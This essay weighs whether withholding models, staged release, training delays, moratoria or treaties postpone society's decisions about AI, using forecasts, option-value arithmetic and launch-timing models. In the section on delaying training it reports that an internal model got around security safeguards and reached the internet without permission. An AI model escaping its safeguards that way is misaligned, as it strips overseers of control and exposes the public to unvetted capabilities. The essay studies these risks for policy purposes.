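# Can withholding or pausing AI postpone society's decisions about it?

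## What would be postponed, and by what means?

Societies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) face lasting choices about who controls the most capable systems, who may use them, how people share the resulting wealth and power, and what machines may do without a human's approval. These are the transition decisions. One proposal for handling them is to hold the technology back for a time. A company can keep a finished model to itself, give outsiders access gradually, or delay training the next one. An industry or a group of states can agree to stop development altogether.

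Waiting is appealing because of what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Option value is high where mistakes are permanent, and several transition decisions carry a risk of lock-in, meaning that an arrangement becomes so hard to reverse that it binds later generations. But a delay preserves the option only if it postpones the decision that would be hard to reverse. A company that keeps a model off the market delays its own sales, but it may not delay any of those decisions.

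### A century of change in a decade

The worry about time comes largely from forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI does most AI research and its capabilities therefore rise much faster than before. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), researchers at the AI nonprofit Forethought, argue that AI capable of doing human researchers' work could drive a century of technological progress within a decade, and that society would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

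Their reasoning starts from growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. When they wrote, AI research effort, measured by the number of people who could do the same work, was growing roughly 25-fold a year. That figure combines two trends. The compute available for running models (the chips, data centres and electricity that training and running AI require) grew 2.5-fold a year, and better software let the same compute do ten times as much work each year. While AI does a small share of the world's research, its growth barely affects the total, but once AI contributes as much as humans do, its growth mostly determines how fast the total grows.

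They estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the ten years, allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. They then raise the requirement to 10,000 times, because drug trials and particle accelerators do not run faster when more minds are thinking about them. Even their conservative projection exceeds that requirement, with research effort growing ten-million-fold although training compute stops growing and AI's improvements to its own software do not snowball. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

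The step from thinking to technology is the doubtful one. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could raise it even if medicine stood still. That may well be right about the average, but it is less informative about any particular decision, since new theorems do not make it more urgent to decide who owns an asteroid. As for AI itself, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, so he sees the work from inside, but he was also arguing for a policy.

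To illustrate the speed, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if the decision had been made within even 24 hours, it would have been different and much riskier.

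People do not speed up when technology does. If everything sped up equally, only the dates would change. To show the difference, MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine that technology changes as much as it did over the real century, but every person is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Legislatures are slow too, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress can spend four years on one law, and in that time AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

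MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee a varied set of decisions, including how to control automated armies and police. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse to obey, and completely loyal machines would remove that check. Someone has to decide whose orders these machines follow and which orders they must refuse, including what they should do when a president's command may conflict with the constitution.

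Access to dangerous capabilities raises a different problem, because the skill that lets an engineer find and fix a software flaw also lets a thief exploit it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want as many people as possible to have help from very capable AI, but they want to keep some knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon, out of reach. This leaves open which knowledge should be restricted and who should decide.

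Another question that could be postponed is whether AI systems have interests that the law should protect and, if so, which rights they should have. No one knows what makes a system conscious, and familiar principles work badly when a person can be copied like a computer file. For example, giving each running copy one vote would let whichever system copied itself fastest decide elections.

A century of progress in ten years could soon make it practical to claim resources in space, which now seems a remote prospect. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country or company to capture the rest could turn a short technological lead into a permanent advantage in resources. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and a replacement written in haste might last as long.

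These questions would not all need answers at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect attempts to seize power with AI's help to come early, before anyone has a superintelligent adviser to consult, and nanotechnology to come late. They accept that some preparation can wait, but warn that some opportunities will be lost in the meantime. They list slowing the explosion among the possible remedies.

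### From training to published weights

Every way of withholding or pausing AI acts at some stage of a model's path from training to public release. In training, the developer uses a large amount of compute to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The longest and most expensive part is usually pre-training, on a vast body of text and other data. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

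The next stage is internal use, when a developer uses a model it has not released. Staff may write software with it, test its safety or use it for AI research. Outsiders usually learn of this stage afterwards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find security flaws, an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later.

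A developer may then offer restricted access to chosen organisations, or a general release, which lets the public use the model through an app or a programming interface (API) while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. A developer can also do both. Anthropic released a later model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

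The last step is to publish the weights for anyone to download. "Open-weight" is a more accurate term for such models than the common "open source", because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Unlike the earlier steps, publishing the weights is irreversible, which is why the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises choosing the release channel with care.

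| Step | Who can use the model | Ways of holding back before this step | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody yet | Delay in training, pause, moratorium, treaty | Yes, by stopping the run |
| Internal use | The developer's staff and automated systems | Waiting period before use in AI research | Yes |
| Restricted access | Chosen organisations | Non-deployment | Yes, by cutting off access |
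| General release | The public, on the developer's terms | Staged release that stops at chosen users | Yes, by withdrawing the service |
| Published weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Staged release that keeps the weights closed | No |

Developers differ widely in how long they take to publish a model's weights after announcing it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five models whose weights became public. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were published on the day each model was announced. The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its hosted service when it announced the model in July 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so a small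 hospital could download the model but not run it.

Non-deployment means building a model, and possibly using it internally, but not offering it to outside users. Staged release offers the model to outside users in steps, with more users or stronger versions at each step and checks in between. Irene Solaiman writes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the intervals are used to watch for malicious use and study possible harms, which generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years. If the early stages run on a hosted service, the developer can also update or shut down every copy when a problem appears, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024).

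Delaying training takes effect before there is a finished model to withhold. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027, and that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later ones. This wait restricts internal use, which is unusual because most proposals concern what outsiders may do.

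Such measures are forms of pacing, which means slowing the rate of capability gains without stopping them. A pause is a temporary stop to training or improving the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow down but calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His September essay suggested that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on safety, and that it would also give the public time to deliberate.

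A moratorium is a pause that binds a whole profession, industry or group of states by agreement or law. An industry moratorium would remove some of the pressure on a cautious company, since its rivals would have to stop too. But even milder joint action faces obstacles. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and would need government support. A treaty would extend the pause to developers in every country that signed and kept to it.

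The outcome of a pause depends more on trust as more parties join. One party might attempt a breakout, meaning it resumes development secretly or openly. The response window is the time the others then have to react before that party's lead becomes decisive. Even a pause that everyone honours can leave an overhang of unused capacity, such as stockpiled chips, which speeds progress when the pause ends.

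### Access, capability and choice

A delay can postpone the public's access to a model, the existence of a capability, or the social choice that the capability raises. Withholding a model or releasing it in stages delays access. A delay in training, a moratorium or a treaty delays the capability itself, at least among the developers who comply. None of these directly postpones the social choice. Parliament could decide who commands automated police years before anyone builds them. Society can also leave a question open after the technology arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people could first work out, with help from better AI, how to govern what lies there.

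Withholding a model also delays some groups more than others. Commey points out that it delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability, such as theft, a foreign model or their own research. In his model, the chance that a group has found an adequate substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which it finds one. With his illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would be equipped after a year. Nobody has measured the real rates. Even if attackers do find substitutes faster, that alone would not justify open release, which is irreversible and also equips casual attackers who had no substitute.

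A company can delay public access to an AI model without delaying decisions about its use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, the company said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic and eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, were using it, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also had access.

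The decision about who may hold such a tool was not postponed either. Anthropic made the first choice when it picked the recipients. By late April the US National Security Agency was using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic then proposed to admit about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to around 120, but the White House objected on security grounds, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Officials reportedly also feared that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve them without slowing the government's own use. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) described the administration as now shaping policy on who gets the most advanced systems.

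The German broadcaster DW reported that when the government later allowed more than 100 organisations to use Mythos 5, it did not disclose how it would vet them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he disliked the idea of the government "picking the customers". These decisions fall well short of lock-in, because they were about particular models and a later administration could reverse them. But a few executives and officials were already making them while the public had no access to Mythos Preview.

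Any attempt to hold AI back faces two tests, which are whether the decision was still open when the restraint ended and whether the restraint lasted despite rivals, leaks and commercial pressure. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but it failed the second test when the weights leaked after twelve days.

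## Is holding back itself a decision?

People who object to postponing AI often say that not deciding is also deciding. This slogan combines three claims: that refusing to build or release AI has consequences, that it removes options, and that it passes the choice to someone else. Each can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

The slogan can also be used against both sides, since a company that withholds a model has made a choice and so has a government that lets development continue. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre calls the current race between AI companies an implicit choice and wants governments to make an explicit one. Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

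### What waiting costs

To show that a refusal has consequences, one has to compare it with what would otherwise have happened. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom does this for people alive today. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure most of what kills them. He likens building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, which a person can safely decline to play.

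At that rate, about 62 million people die in a year, which is the most deaths that a year's delay could cause. These deaths can be attributed to the delay only if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived a year earlier and saved people as soon as it came. Withholding a model that a rival matches a month later results in far fewer deaths.

Aguirre accepts that delayed cures would be a real loss, but argues that if people wait until AI is safe, almost everyone will still get the benefits. That is reasonable for a wait of a year or two. But over twenty years, at today's rate, about 1.2 billion people would die, equal to roughly 15% of the present world population. Aguirre also expects narrower tools to provide many of the benefits in the meantime. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for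 GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model released in 2023.

Withholding an AI system can harm people without settling any of society's decisions about AI. Suppose a hospital has to wait a year for a better diagnostic system. Some patients will be worse off, but lawmakers will be as free afterward as they were before to decide whether a machine may treat people without a doctor's approval.

### Who decides instead

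Showing that a refusal passes the choice to someone else requires identifying who makes it instead and showing that they would not have made it anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect that the choice will pass to others. If a technology speeds up growth but is dangerous, the companies and countries most willing to take shortcuts get ahead, and the more careful ones face pressure to lower their standards. Even sensible rules, such as mandatory tests before release, can then help whoever ignores them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such rules would probably need international agreement to be effective.

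In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) expected that if only some Western countries paused, the researchers who cared least about safety would join laboratories elsewhere, perhaps working remotely. Belrose also expected governments outside the pause to spend more to overtake the pausing countries, and illegal laboratories inside those countries to rent computers abroad. The essay was part of a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but who, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help.

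A pause can also change who within a country makes the decisions about AI. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work from companies into the military. The public would know less about it, and a small group might find it easier to seize power with AI's help.

These are predictions, and they do not apply to every kind of restraint. A company that withholds one model does not drive researchers abroad, but it still decides who can use that model, as Anthropic did when it picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. If a rival would have finished first anyway, refusing to build a model has little effect on who decides.

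### Windows that close during the wait

Waiting closes an option that people could have taken at the start of the wait but cannot take at the end. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a bargain between the United States and China. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it builds superintelligence first. Both have a reason to sign while neither knows who will win, because a country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than a 20% chance of controlling all of them.

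A sure 20% of a vast fortune and a 20% chance of all of it give the same share on average. The sure share is better because the first part of the fortune matters more than the last. If, for illustration, the value of a share is its square root, a sure 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × 1, or 0.20.

Once one side has won, it has everything and gains nothing by sharing. But the bargain does not disappear all at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to a leader with an 80% chance of winning, who should prefer a sure 80% to the gamble. If each side's share matches its chance of winning, the square-root assumption gives these values:

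| Chance of winning | Value of the gamble | Value of a sure share of the same size | Gain from the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the leader grows more certain of winning, it gains less from a deal and has less reason to offer its rival much. On this assumption, half of everything is worth 71% as much as all of it, so the leader would refuse an equal split once its chance of winning passed 71%, well before the race is over.

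The reasoning assumes that both sides are cautious. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might prefer to gamble at any odds. The reasoning also assumes that the winner will keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such a promise is very hard to make credible.

Whether waiting ends this chance for an agreement depends on who waits. If all the leading developers stop together, each side's odds of winning may stay roughly the same, and governments have longer to negotiate. If one side stops alone, it soon becomes clearer who will win, and the other side has less reason to sign an agreement.

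The same thing can happen within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no person or small group should be able to take complete control of the government. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that agreement to weaken as it becomes clearer who stands to gain power from AI, because those people will resist limits on that power.

AI researchers may also lose the option of refusing, as a group, to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. They have this option because companies need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union for this purpose soon, since they will lose most of their influence once AI does the research. A pause in AI development would give them longer to organise.

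Other opportunities to influence decisions about AI will pass whether or not AI advances. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these may affect how readily countries later build armies of drones. Diplomats will keep negotiating even if a company delays a model. If people who worry about AI stay out of the talks until they know more, others will write the rules.

Institutions need time too. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligence would necessarily make this much faster. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, and replacing them can take months or longer, so whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been elected or appointed long before. A five-year pause would leave enough time for a treaty that takes four years to negotiate, but only if talks began in the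 first year.

### Why refusal and release are not symmetrical

Releasing a model's weights and refusing to release them are not equivalent decisions, because published weights cannot be recalled. Aguirre adds that users can remove most safety measures from a model whose weights are public, and generally do.

Aguirre thinks the problem begins before release, because once a company has spent heavily on a powerful system, it will be under great pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal or leak it. Building first and deciding later is therefore not entirely neutral.

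The difference is much smaller for a hosted service, although customers may depend on it by the time the developer wants to withdraw it. Some effects of a refusal are also permanent. A patient may die during the wait, or two governments may fail to sign an equal bargain before their odds become uneven.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying difficulty as a dilemma of control. He argued that a society can control a technology while it is new, but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control is "costly and slow" (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

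The dilemma gives reasons both for and against holding a technology back. If control gets harder with time, it makes sense to hold a technology back before it spreads. But holding it back keeps people ignorant of its effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that these effects become evident only as people deploy the technology and build it into social and economic life. Belrose makes a similar point about AI safety research. Before 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on, and in Belrose's view their theories did very little good and may have done harm.

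Ignorance also makes it hard to choose when to pause. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would help.

Collingridge wanted societies to favour technologies whose mistakes they could correct, to keep several technical options open and to stop any one of them from becoming entrenched. He recommended neither refusing technologies nor developing them at full speed. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought that many small units left more options than a few very large ones that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure. For AI, his advice favours a limited release that the developer can reverse, because people learn from it while they can still act. That advice is harder to reconcile with how companies now build the most capable models, in a few enormous data centres.

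Some of the appeal of waiting may just be a preference for things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006) collect evidence of this bias in *The Reversal Test*. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About 90% kept what they had.

In another study, California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Those other customers were about as likely to keep their own service, with 58.3% choosing it and only 5.8% preferring the more reliable one.

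Bostrom and Ord ask people who think that increasing some quantity would be bad whether reducing it would be good. Anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord devised this test for objections to raising human intelligence, but it also applies to the speed of AI development. Someone who thinks that slowing down would do harm should say whether speeding up would do good, and vice versa.

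The test therefore counts against anyone who defends the present pace merely because it is the present one. MacAskill and Moorhouse pass it easily because they want to slow the fastest part of an intelligence explosion but also consider starting it sooner, to spread the change over more years.

Aguirre would stop AI near its present level because he thinks people can probably manage today's systems but could not control much more capable ones. He may be wrong, but this is a reason for drawing the line there. Bostrom and Ord themselves accept that a preference for the status quo can be justified, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong entry *Reversal test*. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognise, and that people can meet its burden of proof in a way they overlooked. For AI, the most obvious reason to stay at the present level is irreversibility.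 Someone may accept that level only because it will be possible to go further later, but not to go back.

### A pause that might never end

The argument from reversibility assumes that somebody will eventually end the pause. Belrose opposes a global pause, arguing that governments are unlikely ever to agree on one and that the global authority needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Belrose refers readers to Matthew Barnett's contribution to the same debate, on the possibility of an indefinite pause, for a longer version of the second argument.

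Enforcing a pause is likely to become more intrusive over time. As long as only a few huge data centres can train the most capable models, inspectors can watch those. But Belrose points out that hardware gets cheaper and smaller. If ordinary computers could ever train such models, inspectors would have to watch almost everyone.

Aguirre wants a lasting limit, but only on some AI systems. He would stop developers from building systems that are at once highly autonomous, broadly capable and as intelligent as the best humans, and above all from building superintelligence. Developers could still build systems with only one or two of these properties if the systems passed safety checks, which would be stricter for the more dangerous combinations.

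His plan would enforce the limit by capping compute at 10²⁷ calculations to train a model and 10²⁰ calculations per second to run one. The US government would begin by asking companies to stop training runs above the cap and urging other countries to do the same. It could lift the pause if those countries refused. Later, an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites would oversee the limit. Chips could report how much computing they had done and stop working unless they received regular permission. They could also require approval from several parties, so that no single government controlled them.

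Aguirre thinks this would need little surveillance, because only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. That is plausible at first, but he also cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold every year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, a model that once took 10²⁷ calculations to train would take about 10²⁵ five years later. Under Aguirre's plan, companies would only have to register training runs of that size. The agency would have to keep lowering the cap and inspecting more computers, so Belrose's worry would become more serious over time.

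Aguirre thinks states could agree to raise the cap once developers offered strong guarantees of safety and people around the world had discussed whether to go further. But states might never raise it, even if everyone intended the pause to be temporary.

Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the date for launching superintelligence arrives, leaders may say "not today", and say it again at each new date. This could happen even if nobody was inconsistent, because if the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, each generation may have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades.

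Some pauses are much easier to end than others. Bostrom notes that a leading company can use up its lead on extra safety work, but this pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if it comes from a popular movement against AI. A tightly enforced global ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. A looser pause may be easier to end, but it may also leave the choice to less careful developers. A treaty that clearly set out how the pause would end could reduce the risk of permanence.

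### Who may refuse for everyone?

Aguirre argues that humanity as a whole should decide whether to build superintelligence, and that nearly everyone is now shut out of the discussion. But his plan begins with a request from the US executive and depends on the United States and China each deciding to hold back, so most people would have little more say in such a pause than they now have in the race to build superintelligence.

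Both pausing AI and pressing ahead impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Someone who is gravely ill may die waiting for a cure that healthier people decided to delay. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, then 58, writes that Dario Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström will survive to 65 or die in an AI catastrophe. He regards the case for moving quickly, including Bostrom's, as abhorrent.

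A decision to hold back needs more authority the more people it binds. A company can withhold its own model without asking anyone, because others remain free to build something similar. Publishing the weights needs a much better justification because it affects everyone and nobody can undo it, but a single company can currently make that choice too.

A national moratorium binds a whole country, but voters can remove the politicians who pass it. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that such proposals are a political mistake even for people who share their supporters' fears. Congress would answer to Americans for the bill, but not to the people abroad who might gain or lose by it. A global ban would bind everyone, so it most needs broad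 consent.

Consent on that scale is slow to obtain and can be superficial. Genus and Stirling note that public consultations about technology often have little influence, while officials and researchers make the important commitments elsewhere, sometimes much earlier. A public vote for an AI pause would mean little if the government had already exempted its army.

A short pause needs less consent than a long one. A government could order a three-month halt on its own authority but need a legislative vote to extend it. Development would then resume unless elected representatives chose to prolong the pause, and they would have to defend that choice in public each time.

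## When is it worth waiting?

Even a government with full authority to order a pause needs a reason to think that the extra time will be useful. Economists worked out a general answer in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Developers who leave the land alone can still build on it later, but nobody can restore it once they have built. If people will know more about the area's value in a few years, leaving it alone is worth more than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. This extra worth is called option value, and it exists even for someone who does not mind taking risks. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

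Irreversibility alone does not create option value. The wait must also bring information that could change the decision.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has finished a powerful model. There is an 80% chance that releasing it would do good worth 10, and a 20% chance that it would do permanent harm worth −30. These invented numbers count the effects on everyone, not just the company. Waiting a year lowers the benefit from 10 to 8.5.

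| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2.0 |
| Wait a year and learn which case holds | 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 0 | 6.8 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0.8 × 8.5 − 0.2 × 30 | 0.8 |

Waiting is worth far more than an immediate release if the company learns whether the model is harmful, because it can then withhold a harmful one. If it learns nothing, it faces the same uncertainty a year later, with less to gain from release.

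Real tests fall in between. Suppose a test gives the right answer with probability *r* in either case, and the company releases the model only if it passes. Waiting is worth 6.8*r* − 6(1 − *r*), which exceeds 2 only if *r* is greater than 5/8.

Whether a release can be reversed matters just as much. If the company could withdraw a harmful model quickly, so that the damage was only −3, releasing it now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3, or 7.4. That is better than waiting, even if waiting would bring perfect information. The case for delay is therefore much stronger for publishing a model's weights, which can't be withdrawn, than for opening a hosted service.

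Waiting is also worth less if a rival might release first. Suppose that with probability *p* a less careful company releases a similar model first, and the average result is then −1. Waiting for perfect information is then worth 6.8(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 6.8 − 7.8*p*. At *p* = 50% this is 2.9, so waiting is still better. Once *p* passes about 62%, releasing at once is better.

### Adopting a technology one industry at a time

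Society can wait to adopt a technology in some industries while adopting it in others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy whose industries can each switch to a new technology at a different time. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

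An industry should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the industry. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The term in brackets is the loss from being unable to switch back: the future output of the old technology plus the damage (δ) beyond what the new technology produces. The discount rate, ρ, converts future amounts into present values.

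In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if it is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the initial risk is 1% a year. A disaster would leave half of the industries that have switched stuck, so an industry's yearly risk of getting stuck is 0.5%. With a discount rate of 4% and growth of 2%, the old technology's future output is worth 50 times its current yearly output. Multiplying 50 by 0.5% gives 25%, so even in the safest industries the new technology should be at least 25% better before anyone switches.

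That hurdle falls as years pass without incident. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, its lead reaches the hurdle after about 18 years, when both are about 11.5%. The most dangerous industries switch to it after about 40 years.

Surprisingly, faster growth can delay full adoption. If the new technology grows 1.8 points faster instead of 0.6, the first industries switch sooner, after about nine years, but the last ones wait almost 60 years. They wait because a more capable technology does more damage when misused, and because faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of it. This result holds only if the damage would be larger than the technology's output. When damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

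Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Industries might also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They prove that, in their model, a government can always improve the outcome by barring the most dangerous industries from using the technology for some time.

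This argument supports slow adoption, not a pause in development. In the model, the new technology keeps improving while industries wait, much as a company's unreleased AI models do. The model also has only one economy, so no foreign rival gains from the delay.

The most questionable assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But if Collingridge was right that harms become clear only through use, people would learn little while AI was kept out of every industry, and the wait would look more like the third row of the table above. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it might then be worth trying the technology in a few industries.

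### The cost of delay in lives

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if the launch might kill everyone. He weighs that risk against the deaths that continue during a delay, the other dangers that better AI might reduce, and the longer wait for a better life.

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%.

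Launching later may be better than either choice if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. It is worth waiting as long as another month of research saves more expected life than people lose through ordinary deaths in that month. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. Some of Bostrom's results are:

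| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the danger is great and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the danger barely falls.

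The best launch date can depend heavily on the assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once in the basic version. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best delay is 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again, and if people value extra years less the more they already have, the best delay is 4.4 years. All of these assumptions are reasonable, so such a table is not a sound basis for choosing a launch date.

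Bostrom's advice about when to pause is more robust. He expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test that system directly. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid gains. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and pausing there, in many cases for a few months or years.

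He also replaces the fixed launch date with a rule. In one version, researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by a fifth, and the launch comes sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. As in the invented example, the tests are valuable only if their results can change the launch decision.

The biggest limitation is that Bostrom counts only people already alive. In a comment on the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct view or the one he would endorse overall. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. But counting humanity's survival does not always favour great caution. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder weighed the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised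 how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

Bostrom thinks that even among people alive today, those who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable.

### Promising safety and speed together

Bostrom's best delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger. Nobody has measured that rate, so a regulator would have to write its rules without knowing it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether the regulator could still guarantee both a ceiling on risk and a deadline for development. The ceiling would limit the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The deadline would ensure that every level of capability arrives at most a year later than it would have at full speed, because a rival might take the lead after a longer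 delay.

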